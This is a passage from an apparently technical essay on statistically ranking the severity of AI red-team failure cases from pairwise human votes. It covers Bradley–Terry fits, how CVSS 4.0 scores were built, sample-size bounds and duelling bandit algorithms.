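| D | 0.20 (0.05) | −1.10 (0.25) |

Both methods rank the cases in the order A, B, C, D. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes very closely, which would be rare with real votes. It predicts 13.3 wins for A over B, where A had 13, and its other predictions are off by at most about 0.2 of a vote.

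Whether the order of two neighbours is settled depends on the standard error of the difference between them. It is not safe to judge this from the separate errors in the table, because the scores come from the same votes and their errors are related. The fit gives these differences directly:

| Neighbours | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.36 | −0.03 to 1.40 |
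| B and C | 0.64 | 0.35 | −0.05 to 1.32 |
| C and D | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.09 to 1.55 |

The intervals for the differences between A and B and between B and C include zero, so the order of those pairs is unresolved. C is above D at the usual 95% level, though only just. If the team wants 95% confidence in all three neighbouring pairs at once, the intervals must be wider, and the order of C and D is unresolved too. All non-neighbouring pairs are clearly resolved. For instance, A is 1.32 above C, with a standard error of 0.38.

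The Borda scores give nearly the same result. Their interval for the difference between A and B runs from just above zero to 0.37, while the Bradley–Terry interval narrowly includes zero. Both calculations rely on approximations that are rough with 20 votes per pair, so no decision should depend on whether an interval includes zero.

A and B have only 20 direct votes between them, but their votes against C and D also help to place them. The resulting standard error of 0.36 is about what 34 direct votes would give. This gain depends on the odds multiplying as the model assumes.

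The scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variance in scores that is not estimation error, is above 0.9 for the whole pool, even though some pairs remain unresolved. Chiang and colleagues use a more cautious rule for publishing ranks. They rank a model at one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, and they make the intervals wide enough to cover all the scores at once. On the centred scores, this rule ranks A and B joint first, C second and D third.

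These standard errors also assume that the votes are independent. If the same 20 people judged all six pairs, one rater who finds privacy failures unusually upsetting could sway several pairs in the same direction. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* estimates uncertainty by resampling its stored results and refitting the scores 200 times, and notes that this treats each result as independent and doesn't account for a change of judges. A red team can do better by resampling raters and keeping each rater's votes together, which shows how much the ranking might change with different people from the same pool.

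### How votes made CVSS 4.0

CVSS 4.0 scores come partly from votes like these. An assessor describes a flaw by choosing a value for each of several metrics, such as how an attacker reaches the system and whether the flaw exposes confidential data.

The designers sorted the 15 million possible combinations of values by rule. FIRST's specification sets out six groups of metrics, each with two or three levels of severity:

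- how an attacker gets access
- how complex the attack is
- the harm to the vulnerable system
- the harm to other systems
- whether attackers already exploit the flaw
- whether the harm affects something that the organisation especially needs to protect

The third and sixth groups overlap and together have five possible combinations, which leaves 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets. Elo then turned the experts' comparisons of these sets into points. FIRST's user guide says that a 100-point lead predicts how often an expert would call the higher set more severe, but it doesn't give the percentage. The standard Elo formula gives 64%.

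Five members of a working group of more than 30 then marked the three boundaries between low, medium, high and critical on the ordered list, and the designers averaged their choices. A clustering method assigned scores within each band, so that sets with similar Elo points shared a score. The critical band has only 11 possible scores, from 9.0 to 10.0, while the medium band has 30.

The last step adjusts scores for differences within a set. If a combination is milder than the worst one in its set, its score drops by a fraction of the gap between its set and the sets just below. For example, if that gap averages one point and the combination is 40% of the way down its set, its score drops by 0.4 points. The designers wanted almost any change in a metric to change the score, but by no more than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

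The documentation does not state how large that uncertainty is. It gives no error bars for the 270 sets, and it omits the number of votes, the number of experts who cast them, how often they disagreed and the value of K used. One expert judging every pair of sets would need to make 36,315 comparisons, which would take about 100 hours at ten seconds each. The user guide calls comparing every set with every other "feasible", but does not report whether anyone did it.

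FIRST considers the Elo result stable because the working group's feedback led to similar settings for the algorithm. This is somewhat reassuring about the settings, but a different group of experts might still produce a different order. Publishing the votes would let outsiders check. For the previous version of CVSS, the US standards agency NIST (2022) compared the scoring formula with the opinions of its maintainers.

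The finished scores also no longer measure Elo distances. The designers fitted each band into its own fixed range, so a step from 5.0 to 5.5 may not represent the same difference in expert opinion as a step from 9.0 to 9.5. *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, goes straight from the six groups to the severity band without using numbers. It does this because people often misuse numerical scores and set poor priorities as a result. A red team that only needs tiers could do the same, using votes to place the boundaries and publishing only the bands.

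*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) applies the same table of 270 scores to skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The table can grade a skill that leaks files, but the experts who ordered the sets compared descriptions of software flaws, so their votes don't cover bad medical advice.

### The missing zero

Votes show only which cases are worse than others, not whether any case is acceptable. Adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry score doesn't change the differences between scores or the predicted votes, so the zero point is arbitrary. Thurstone put it at vagrancy, the offence his students judged least serious, but that doesn't mean they thought vagrancy was harmless. In the four-case example, the average score is zero, so C's score is negative, but C could still be a response that gets somebody killed if A and B are worse.

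A pool of catastrophes and a pool of typing errors could even produce identical scores.

The unit is also relative, because it depends on how carefully raters vote. Suppose A wins 90% of careful votes against D, but 30% of raters click at random. A's share falls to 78%, and the distance between the two cases shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27, even though the cases themselves are unchanged.

A team that wants a cutoff for unacceptable cases has to get it from another source. It can add reference cases that it has already judged acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the supermarket's managers agree that a recipe that gives a customer mild food poisoning is just bad enough to block a release. Raters compare this case with the others, and any case that scores above it is unacceptable.

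The reference case's score also has a standard error, which matters most for cases that score near the line. If B were the reference case in the four-case example, A would be over the line and C and D under it, but only D's result would be secure at the 95% level. Extra votes should therefore go to pairs that include the reference case. Several reference cases are better than one, since raters may react unusually to any single case.

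Reference cases can also put two rankings on the same scale. If the food-poisoning case scores 0.5 in March's pool and −0.7 in June's, the team can add 1.2 to all of June's scores. This only works if both pools used the same question and the same kind of raters. With several reference cases, the team can check that each gives roughly the same shift.

Another way to set the boundary is to ask people separately where it lies, as the CVSS designers did with their five members. A team can give assessors the ordered list and ask each of them to mark the first case they would accept. It should publish the individual marks as well as the average. If five people mark positions 12, 15, 18, 20 and 35, the mark at 35 pulls the average up to 20, so the median of 18 is probably a better choice.

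The team can also ask each rater directly whether a case is unacceptable. Chatbot Arena collects similar answers by letting visitors choose "both are bad" instead of a winner. To put such answers on the same scale as the votes, the team can give the threshold for unacceptability its own score, τ, as though it were another case. The chance that a rater calls case i unacceptable is then 1 / (1 + e^−(λi − τ)). Exam designers use the same formula, the Rasch model, for the chance that a candidate passes a test of a given difficulty. Hamilton and colleagues show how Bradley–Terry follows from it.

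Suppose 20 raters each judge the four cases, and 16 call A unacceptable, 13 B, 10 C and 7 D. With the earlier scores held fixed, the best estimate of τ is −0.34. A and B score above τ, D scores below it, and C, at −0.29, is almost exactly at it. τ is the score at which these raters are evenly split on whether a case is unacceptable, which may not be where the company wants its policy. A cautious company might decide to fix D as well, because seven of the 20 raters called it unacceptable.

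## How many comparisons the theory requires

In the four-case example, 20 votes per pair were not enough to determine the order within two of the neighbouring pairs. The number of votes needed to order a pair depends on the gap between its two cases and on how sure the team wants to be.

### Two cases

Suppose the more severe of two cases wins each vote with probability p, and let the gap g be p − 0.5. The team collects m votes and goes with the majority. Let δ be the chance of error the team will accept, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence.

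The usual way to find m uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe the inequality as common in work on bandits. For two cases, the derivation starts with 1, multiplies it by r = √(p / (1 − p)) for every vote for the milder case, and divides it by r for every vote for the more severe one. If the milder case gets at least half the votes, the result is at least 1.

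On average, a single vote multiplies the number by

p/r + (1 − p) × r = 2√(p(1 − p)) = √(1 − 4g²)

If the votes are independent, the average after m votes is (1 − 4g²)^(m/2). A positive number that averages 0.05 can reach 1 at most 5% of the time, so this average is also a ceiling on the chance of a wrong majority. And because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the ceiling is at most e^(−2mg²). Setting that equal to δ gives

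m = ln(1/δ) / (2g²)

The binomial distribution, which gives the exact chance of every possible split of m votes, leads to a lower figure. At 95% confidence, the two compare as follows:

| Win probability | Gap | Votes by the Hoeffding bound | Votes by the binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 150 | 65 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 600 | about 270 |

The bound is more than twice the binomial figure because the inequalities used to derive it are somewhat loose. The difference shrinks as the team demands more confidence. Both figures depend on the gap, which the team doesn't know in advance, so it has to choose the smallest gap it cares about and plan for that.

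Halving the gap between the win probability and 0.5 quadruples the number of votes needed, because the more severe case's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number. With a win probability of 0.60, the more severe case wins 60 of 100 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a tie is two standard deviations below the average. With a win probability of 0.55, it wins 55 on average, and a tie is only one standard deviation below. Restoring the margin to two standard deviations takes 400 votes, with 220 wins on average and a standard deviation of about 10.

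Confidence is much cheaper. Reducing the chance of error from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400 only doubles the bound.

A team that checks the tally after every vote and stops once the lead looks decisive needs a larger lead than a team that fixes the number of votes in advance, because each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky streak. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) uses a test of this kind. After 1,000 votes at 95% confidence, the test stops early only if the share of votes is at least 9.5 percentage points from one half. A team that had fixed the number at 1,000 in advance would need only 4.3 points. The test also caps the number of votes, based on a guess at the gap. For a guess of 0.05, the cap is 738.

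### A hundred cases and perfect raters

Even raters who never made a mistake would need at least log₂(100!), or about 525, comparisons to be sure of putting 100 cases in order. There are about 9 × 10^157 possible orders, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain.

Ordinary sorting comes close to this limit. One method inserts the cases into a sorted list one at a time. It compares each new case with the middle case in the list, then with the middle case of the half where the new one belongs, and so on. For 100 cases, this takes at most 573 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 4,950.

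Sorting needs few comparisons because it uses each answer to choose the next pair. If pairs are chosen at random, even perfect raters would have to judge nearly all of them to recover the full ranking, since only a direct comparison can show which of two adjacent cases is more severe. With 100 cases, a random selection needs about 4,916 of the 4,950 pairs for a 50% chance of including all 99 adjacent ones.

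Votes from imperfect raters give some information about how much two cases differ in severity, so a Bradley–Terry model can order adjacent cases that nobody compared directly. But a chain of comparisons must connect every two cases. If raters never compare one group of cases with another, adding any number to all the scores in one group doesn't change the predicted votes for the comparisons they made.

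*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for connecting a large pool of n cases with random pairs as a selection probability of about (ln n)/n for each pair. For 100 cases, that is about 230 pairs. Even then, there is only about a 40% chance that no case is left out, and raising it to 95% takes about 360 pairs. A team that chooses its pairs deliberately can connect the pool with 99. Connecting the pool makes a ranking possible, but a ranking from one vote on each of 230 pairs would be very unreliable.

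### Exact ranking with imperfect raters

Ren and colleagues' 2019 paper shows how the cost of a full order grows when raters disagree. Let g(i) be the smallest gap between case i and any other case. Their algorithm finds the exact order with probability at least 1 − δ, using at most a constant multiple of this many votes:

sum over all cases i of (1 / g(i)²) × [ln(n/δ) + ln ln(1/g(i))]

The factor 1/g(i)² is the usual scaling for the number of comparisons needed to tell two cases apart. The term ln(n/δ) arises because all n cases must be in the right place at once. The last term is needed because the gaps are not known beforehand, and it is small. With 100 cases, 95% confidence and gaps of 0.015, it is about 1.4, while ln(n/δ) is 7.6.

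Ren and colleagues also proved a lower bound of almost the same form. Any algorithm that works for every pool needs at least some smaller constant multiple of the sum in votes. If win probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, the two bounds match up to a constant factor when δ is small enough or the gaps are not too unequal. Strong stochastic transitivity means that if A ranks above B and B above C, A's win probability against C is at least as high as A's against B and B's against C. Neither constant is specified, so the bounds describe how the required number of votes grows but can't be used to calculate that number for a particular study.

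The cases with the closest neighbours dominate the sum of 1/g(i)² because the gaps are squared. A case with a gap of 0.25 to its nearest neighbour contributes 16, and a case with a gap of 0.015 contributes 4,444, as much as 278 of the well-separated cases.

Comparing both neighbours with other cases, as the Bradley–Terry model does, may reduce the number of votes needed by a constant factor, but it doesn't change how steeply that number rises as gaps shrink. The lower bound allows for such indirect comparisons, and it has the same form even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the algorithm is designed to use it.

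### A worked example

Suppose 100 test cases have Bradley–Terry scores spread evenly over 6 units, which seems a generous range for a red-team pool. The worst case then wins more than 99% of votes against the mildest. Neighbours differ by 6/99, or about 0.06, so the worse of the two wins each vote with probability of about 0.515. To identify the worse one at 95% confidence, the Hoeffding bound requires about 6,500 votes for each neighbouring pair.

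The 99 such pairs together need 646,000 votes, or about $233,000 at the 36 cents a vote that Yan and colleagues paid. Even that doesn't give 95% confidence that the whole order is correct, because the 5% chance of error applies to each pair separately. To have 95% confidence in all 99 pairs at once, the team can divide the 5% among them, which raises the requirement to about 16,500 votes per pair and 1.64 million in total, for $590,000.

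These are the numbers of comparisons needed to confirm an order when somebody already knows which cases are neighbours in the ranking. A real team would have to find that out too.

The team can confirm the ten worst cases by comparing each of the other 99 cases with the 11th. The ten worst should beat it, and the remaining 89 should lose to it. The 10th and 12th cases still need about 6,500 votes each, but the number falls quickly with distance from the 11th. A case two places away needs about 1,600 votes, and the mildest case needs six. The total is about 21,000 votes.

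The team needs even fewer votes if it accepts some mistakes near the boundary. Suppose it allows a case to fall on either side if the case's win probability against the 11th is between 45% and 55%. This covers three cases on each side of the boundary. No case then needs more than about 600 votes, and the total drops to about 7,000.

To sort the cases into five tiers of 20, the team can use the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th cases as boundary markers. It compares each marker with the next, and every other case with the nearest marker on each side. This requires 156 pairs and about 84,000 votes, most of them for comparing the markers with their immediate neighbours. Allowing the same tolerance as before reduces the total to about 27,000 votes.

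| Goal | Pairs compared | Votes for 95% confidence in each pair | Votes for 95% confidence in all pairs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | 99 | 646,000 | 1,640,000 |
| Five tiers, exact | 156 | 84,000 | 225,000 |
| Five tiers, with tolerance | 156 | 27,000 | 73,000 |
| Ten worst, exact | 99 | 21,000 | 54,000 |
| Ten worst, with tolerance | 99 | 7,000 | 18,000 |

Binomial calculations would reduce the figures in the third column by a little over half and those in the fourth by about 30%. The ratios between the goals would stay roughly the same.

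The savings depend on raters agreeing more about cases that are further apart in severity. If the more severe case won 60% of the votes in every pair, however far apart the two cases were, each pair would need 150 votes. Confirming the ten worst cases would then take 99 × 150 = 14,850 votes, the same number as confirming the full order. A team should check on a small sample that raters do agree more about distant pairs before relying on these savings.

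Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, give general bounds for finding the k worst cases. For the exact set, the cost depends on the sum of 1/gap², where each gap is now the distance to the far side of the boundary, not to the nearest neighbour. If the team accepts any k cases that each have a win probability of at least 0.5 − ε against every case left out, the number of votes needed in the hardest pools is proportional to

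(n / ε²) × ln(k/δ)

This no longer depends on the gaps, so a nearly tied pair at the boundary can't use up the budget.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, went further by matching the lower bound exactly, including constants, for models such as Bradley–Terry. Their result applies in the limit as the permitted chance of error approaches zero. At a more typical 1% chance of error, their stopping rule can continue collecting votes for longer than necessary. In some simulations, older methods finished sooner than an idealised version of the new method that was given the best division of votes from the start.

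### What a smaller budget achieves

A team that can't collect 646,000 votes can still get a useful ranking. Canesse and colleagues required at least 50 matches per case, which would mean 2,500 votes for 100 cases. If those votes were spread at random over the pool in the worked example, a Bradley–Terry fit would give each score a standard error of about 0.37, or six places in the ranking. Roughly 320 of the 4,950 pairs would be in the wrong order, leaving about 94% correct.

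Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how the number of misordered pairs falls as votes accumulate when scores are roughly evenly spaced. At first the number falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. It falls exponentially once the average number of votes per pair exceeds about one divided by the spacing between scores. In the worked example, the exponential fall begins at around 16 votes per pair, or 82,000 votes in total, when about 40 pairs would still be misordered.

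Random pairing also wastes votes on pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first case is judged more severe. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.045 if the scores differ by 3 units and 0.0025 if they differ by 6, so a vote between the worst and mildest cases gives about a hundredth as much information as a vote between neighbours. Chen and colleagues therefore use preliminary votes to divide the pool into leagues, then fit scores using only votes between cases of similar severity. Duelling bandit algorithms extend this idea.

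Showing raters several cases at once and asking for the worst reduces the number of questions if the raters are perfect. But Ren and colleagues' 2019 paper shows that if choices follow the natural extension of Bradley–Terry to larger sets, the lower bound for exact ranking has the same form as with pairs. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that when raters name only the winner, learning the full order becomes impossible as the smallest chance of winning approaches zero. If raters saw all 100 cases in the worked example at once, they would pick the mildest about once in 6,800 attempts. This makes the method impractical for ordering the bottom of the list, though that matters less if the team only wants the top.

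### Savings from known features

All the bounds so far treat each case's severity as a separate unknown. If a few known features determine severity, such as how many people a response could reach and how badly it could injure them, the team has far fewer unknowns to estimate.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) represents each item as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and assumes that items are ranked by their distance from an unknown reference point. This assumption rules out most orders. By the paper's counting formula, 100 cases with two features have about 12 million possible orders, so the minimum number of comparisons with perfect raters falls from 525 to 24. With five features, the minimum is about 55.

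Their algorithm goes through the pairs and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers and the features leave the result in doubt. The number of comparisons it needs is, on average, proportional to d × log n, though some arrangements of points require many more. Choosing the questions is essential here too, because with random pairs and two features, the team would need at least 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs for an even chance of finding the order.

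This basic version assumes perfectly consistent answers. Jamieson and Nowak also give a version for raters who make mistakes and repeat them when asked again. That version finds an approximately correct order with a number of comparisons proportional to d × (log n)².

Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, use noisy votes on random pairs to estimate how much each feature counts. They prove that a number of votes proportional to d × N × (log N)³ / ε² is enough to learn these weights to within ε, where d is the number of features and N is the number of cases. This number grows slightly faster than the number of cases, so the guarantee requires no fewer votes than ranking without features. The practical benefit is that the weights also predict the severity of cases nobody has voted on. The proof assumes that the features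 follow a bell-shaped distribution, which yes-or-no features such as "reveals personal data" do not.

For red-team cases, the main difficulty is finding features that determine severity. If the walnut recipe and a recipe with undercooked chicken have the same features, the model has to give them the same score. Fang and colleagues describe models that add an individual score for each case to the contribution from its features. These models are more realistic, but estimating the individual scores again requires votes on each case, which cancels much of the reduction in votes gained by using features.

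An expert could also review a complete draft ranking and point out one pair in the wrong order. The team then revises the ranking and asks again. Alon, Moran and Moran (2026), in *Sorting from Counterexamples*, proved that for n cases this takes a number of rounds proportional to n log n + nk, where k is the number of false corrections. A single false correction can therefore add about n rounds, but only about d if d features determine the order.

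### Independent votes and fixed win probabilities

Most of these vote counts assume that votes are independent and that a pair's win probability never changes. The 6,500 votes for a neighbouring pair should therefore come from something like 6,500 different people. If 20 raters with firm opinions each judged the pair 325 times, they would mostly repeat themselves. An 11 to 9 split among them would settle the order for those 20 people, but it would be weak evidence of how anyone else would order the pair.

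The assumption of fixed probabilities is just as hard to meet when gaps are small. Adjacent cases in the worked example have a win probability of 0.515. That could easily shift by two percentage points, enough to reverse the order, if raters became slightly more worried about privacy during the study, or if they slightly favoured the case on the left and the team forgot to shuffle positions. For a pool like this one, a full order would be doubtful even with unlimited votes.

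Real differences of opinion can also make the votes give the wrong order if the team wants to rank cases by average severity across raters. Suppose 60% of raters find case A somewhat worse than case B and vote for it 88% of the time, a difference of 2 units on the Bradley–Terry scale. The other 40% find B worse by 10 units and almost always vote for B. A wins 53% of the votes, but on average B is worse by 2.8 units. If each person votes only once, adding raters won't reveal this, because a single vote doesn't show how strongly the person feels.

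Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many times each rater must judge the same pair to solve this problem. If the smallest difference in average severity is Δ, the number of repeats needs to grow only with log(1/Δ). One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average. Their proof assumes that a rater's repeated answers are independent, but a rater who remembers the pair may give the same answer again.

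## Choosing the next pair with duelling bandits

Duelling bandit algorithms use the votes so far to choose the next pair, which avoids many of the votes that random pairing wastes. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the original bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which to play next. In the duelling version, the gambler plays two machines and learns only which one did better. For severity ranking, the machines are test cases and each duel is a vote on which of two cases is more severe.

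Busa-Fekete and colleagues distinguish two aims, one of which is to keep regret low while learning. The regret of a vote is the average of the best arm's gaps against the two cases in the pair, where the best arm is the most severe case. In the four-case example, A won 65% of its votes against B and 80% against C. If those are the true win probabilities, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.30, and a vote between B and C has a regret of 0.225. A vote between A and itself has zero regret, so an algorithm that minimises regret ends up pairing A with itself indefinitely.

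Low regret matters to a search engine that tests ranking methods on its users, because every trial of a poor method gives someone poor results. It matters much less for ranking test cases by severity, because a vote between two mild cases costs no more to collect than a vote between two grave ones.

The other aim, and usually the red team's, is to reach a correct final answer with as few votes as possible, regardless of which pairs are compared. The team can set the confidence it needs and run the algorithm until it reaches that level, or set the number of votes and accept the resulting confidence. Researchers designed many of the best-known algorithms for low regret, but a team can still use one by stopping after a set number of votes and taking the current leader.

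### The worst case and the full order

Most duelling bandits look for a single winner, which here means the most severe case. There are several definitions of a winner:

- A Condorcet winner wins a majority of votes against every other case.
- A Copeland winner wins majorities against the largest number of other cases.
- A Borda winner has the highest Borda score.

These can be different cases. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, X is the Condorcet and Copeland winner but Y is the Borda winner. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all three definitions pick the same case. There is always at least one Copeland winner, but there may be no Condorcet winner if majorities form a cycle. Condorcet winners may be common in practice. Mohankumar and Khapra (2022), in *Active Evaluation*, found one in each of the 13 datasets they examined of human judgements on text-generating systems.

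Finding the worst case takes far fewer comparisons than ordering all the cases. With perfect raters, a knockout tournament finds the worst of 100 cases in 99 comparisons, while a full order needs at least 525. The difference is larger with real votes. In the worked example of 100 evenly spaced cases, confirming the worst one takes about 11,000 votes by the Hoeffding bound, against 646,000 for the full order. An algorithm designed to find only the worst case saves votes by collecting fewer on the other cases, so its output isn't a reliable ranking of them.

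### Double Thompson Sampling

Double Thompson Sampling looks for a Copeland winner. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, use it to choose between prompts for a language model, and their version also works for test cases. For each pair, it keeps a range of plausible win probabilities. If case i has won W of its N votes against case j, the range is

W/N ± √(α × ln t / N)

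where t is the number of the current round and α is a setting that controls how cautious the algorithm is. In the four-case example, each pair has 20 votes and the next round is number 121. With α at 0.5, the range extends 0.35 either side of the observed share. The algorithm then chooses the next pair as follows:

1. **Find the contenders.** It counts how many opponents each case could still beat, meaning that the top of the range is at least 0.5, and keeps the cases with the highest count. A, B and C could each still beat all three opponents. D drops out, because it won 10% of its votes against A and the top of that range is only 0.45.
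2. **Choose the first case.** For each contender, it draws a random win probability against every other case from a beta distribution, which gives more weight to values that fit the votes better. It picks the contender that comes out ahead in the most draws. This is usually A, but a draw for B against A exceeds one half about 9% of the time, so B still gets some chances.
3. **Choose the opponent.** If the first case is A, it ignores D, which A has clearly beaten. It makes fresh draws for B and C and picks whichever has the higher chance of beating A. This is B about 85% of the time.
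4. **Collect a vote** and update the counts.

The next vote therefore most often goes to A and B, the pair that decides which case is worst. The order of B and C is about as uncertain, but that pair gets fewer votes because it matters less for identifying the worst case.

Relative upper confidence bound (RUCB) is similar but uses the tops of the ranges instead of random draws. It picks a case that could still beat all the others, then the opponent that looks most likely to beat it.

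### Active ranking

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, describe an algorithm that can produce a top k, tiers or a full order. The team first decides where the boundaries go. For the ten worst of 100 cases, there is one boundary, after the tenth. For five equal tiers there are four, and for a full order there is one after every case. Each round then has three steps:

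1. Compare every case that still has no tier with a random case from the whole pool. The share of these votes that a case wins is an estimate of its Borda score.
2. Sort the remaining cases by that estimate.
3. Assign a case to a tier, and stop choosing it for new comparisons, once its estimate is clear of the nearest cases across its boundaries by a safety margin.

The margin shrinks as votes accumulate. After t rounds, with n cases and a permitted chance of error δ, it is

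4 × √(ln(125n × ln(1.12t) / δ) / t)

Cases far from a boundary leave early, so later votes go to the doubtful ones. Heckel and colleagues compare this with a non-adaptive method that gives every case the same number of votes. To find the top k, the non-adaptive method needs a total proportional to n × ln n / gap², where the gap is the difference in Borda score between the two cases on either side of the boundary. Every case gets as many votes as that hardest pair needs. The adaptive total is roughly the sum of 1/gap² over all cases, where each case's gap is its own distance from the boundary.

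If 100 cases have evenly spaced Borda scores and the team wants the ten worst, the adaptive sum is about 30 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the team wants a full ranking instead, the sum is hardly smaller, because every case is next to a boundary. Dropping clear losers early should therefore help with a goal like that of Canesse and colleagues, who needed only the top 200 failures of each model.

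The proven margin requires far too many votes for human raters. With 100 cases and 95% confidence, separating a case from a boundary case 0.2 away in Borda score takes about 5,800 votes. Heckel and colleagues also tried a smaller, unproven margin, which reduces this to about 210 votes. Errors stayed within the permitted rate in their simulations, but those simulations had only five items with widely spaced scores.

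### How little a model can save

The active ranking algorithm ignores the Bradley–Terry model, which seems wasteful. If the model is right, a vote between A and C says something about B too. Heckel and colleagues proved that this helps less than one might expect. When no win probability is close to 0 or 1, even an algorithm that knows the exact form of the model can save at most a logarithmic factor. On average it still needs at least

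c × ln(1/(2δ)) × (the sum of 1/gap² over all cases)

votes, where c depends on the most lopsided pair in the pool. For Bradley–Terry, c is 0.164 if no case wins more than 62.5% of votes against another, and 0.07 if none wins more than 75%.

The condition about lopsided pairs matters for red teams. In the worked example, the most severe case beats the mildest more than 99% of the time, and c falls to about one ten-millionth, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. When raters always agree, the number of comparisons needed to find the most severe case grows in proportion to n log n for a sorting algorithm and n² log n for active ranking. Raters are closer to always agreeing on a pool that ranges from typing errors to instructions for poisoning somebody than on a pool of similar failures.

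But algorithms that rely on structure can fail when the structure is missing. Heckel and colleagues simulated ten items that followed Bradley–Terry, then replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers. Active ranking still found the right item, but two algorithms that assume more about the votes needed many more comparisons and often gave the wrong answer, even after fairly small departures from the model.

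### Binary insertion with human votes

Sorting algorithms skip most lopsided pairs. Binary insertion, which places each new case by repeatedly halving a sorted list, needs at most seven comparisons to add the hundredth case.

One wrong answer sends the case to the wrong part of the list. If each vote is right 90% of the time, the chance that all seven are right is only 48%. Taking the majority of five votes at each step raises that chance to 94% but requires five times as many votes. Extra votes help most in the early steps, because the candidates are close together by the last few and mistakes there do little harm.

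*Active Ranking of Experts Based on their Performances in Many Tasks* (2023) gives a version that guarantees a limit on the total chance of error. Each step collects evidence until one side is clearly ahead. Since 100 items need at most 700 steps, each step is allowed 1/700 of that total. With human votes, the team would also need to cap the number of votes on nearly tied pairs, or one insertion could use up the vote budget.

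Sorting has worked with human raters, though on a simpler task. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), raters judged flaws in medical images. Two of them sorted 50 images with 206 and 211 comparisons, instead of the 1,225 needed to judge every pair. Agreement between raters was slightly higher with sorting (0.77 against 0.71). But the time fell only from 25.1 minutes to 10.6, because each comparison took about three seconds instead of 1.2. Sorting mostly asks raters to compare similar images, which probably take longer to judge. Counting votes may therefore overstate how much money sorting saves.

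Quicksort is another option. It compares every case with one randomly chosen case, splits the pool into those judged worse and those judged milder, and repeats this within each part. For 100 cases, it takes about 650 comparisons on average. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, by Maystre and Grossglauser, gives favourable guarantees for Quicksort when votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. A team can repeat the sort with new raters and fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes together, so that it doesn't have to trust any single answer.

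An AI model can also supply a draft order. *Sorting with Predictions* (2023) describes a search that starts at an item's predicted position and looks one place away, then two, then four, and so on, until it has passed the right position. The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the prediction's error, so a fairly good draft saves many comparisons and a bad one adds few.

*EZ-Sort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2025) applies the idea to images. A vision model puts the images in rough order, and people then help to sort them, in a process that accounts for how uncertain each comparison is. Park et al. (2026) note that in such rough orderings the model easily separates infants from elderly people but often misorders faces of similar age. This suits human sorting, because people only have to settle the close pairs. The danger in ranking severity is that a model may be wrong, with high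 confidence, about a whole kind of harm. If it places all financial fraud too low and the team never checks the high-confidence pairs, raters cannot correct the error.

### Tests on search results

Yan and colleagues tested whether duelling bandits would suit human judges. They simulated pools of 100 items in two deliberately extreme settings. In the first, the items had a strict order, and the better item won 75% of votes in every pair, however far apart the two were in that order. In the second, two equally good items each won 75% of votes against the other 98, which were tied with one another. Each algorithm ran 1,000 times in each setting, with at most 1,000 votes per run.

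Double Thompson Sampling was one of three algorithms that came from the bandit literature. Another, Merge Double Thompson Sampling, works on small batches of items and merges the batches as it eliminates losers. The third, Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits, pairs items at random and drops those that fall clearly behind the leader.

The fourth was a simpler pruning method that Charles Clarke, one of the team, had developed with other colleagues. It compares each item with at least seven random others and drops those that lose most of their votes. It repeats this until nine or fewer are left, then collects one vote on every remaining pair. Yan and colleagues also tried collecting a second vote on each of the final pairs.

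| Algorithm | Found the best item (strict order) | Found at least one of two winners (many ties) | Most votes on any one pair (strict order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 12.4% | 71.7% | 4–24 |
| Merge Double Thompson Sampling | 10.8% | 63.9% | 31–93 |
| Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits | 14.1% | 76.9% | 2–5 |
| Pruning | 50.2% | 76.0% | 2–5 |
| Pruning with a second final vote | 51.0% | 81.4% | 3–6 |

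Pruning did best in the strict order and used only 599 to 759 votes, or up to 781 with the second final vote, but it missed the best item about half the time. One reason is that an item that wins 75% of its votes still has a 7% chance of losing most of seven comparisons, and over four rounds the chance that it is pruned grows to about 25%. Using 15 comparisons per round would reduce the risk per round to under 2% but roughly double the number of votes. Many of the successes were also ties, because pruning returned two or more items as joint best in nearly half the runs. The second final vote cut this to 29%.

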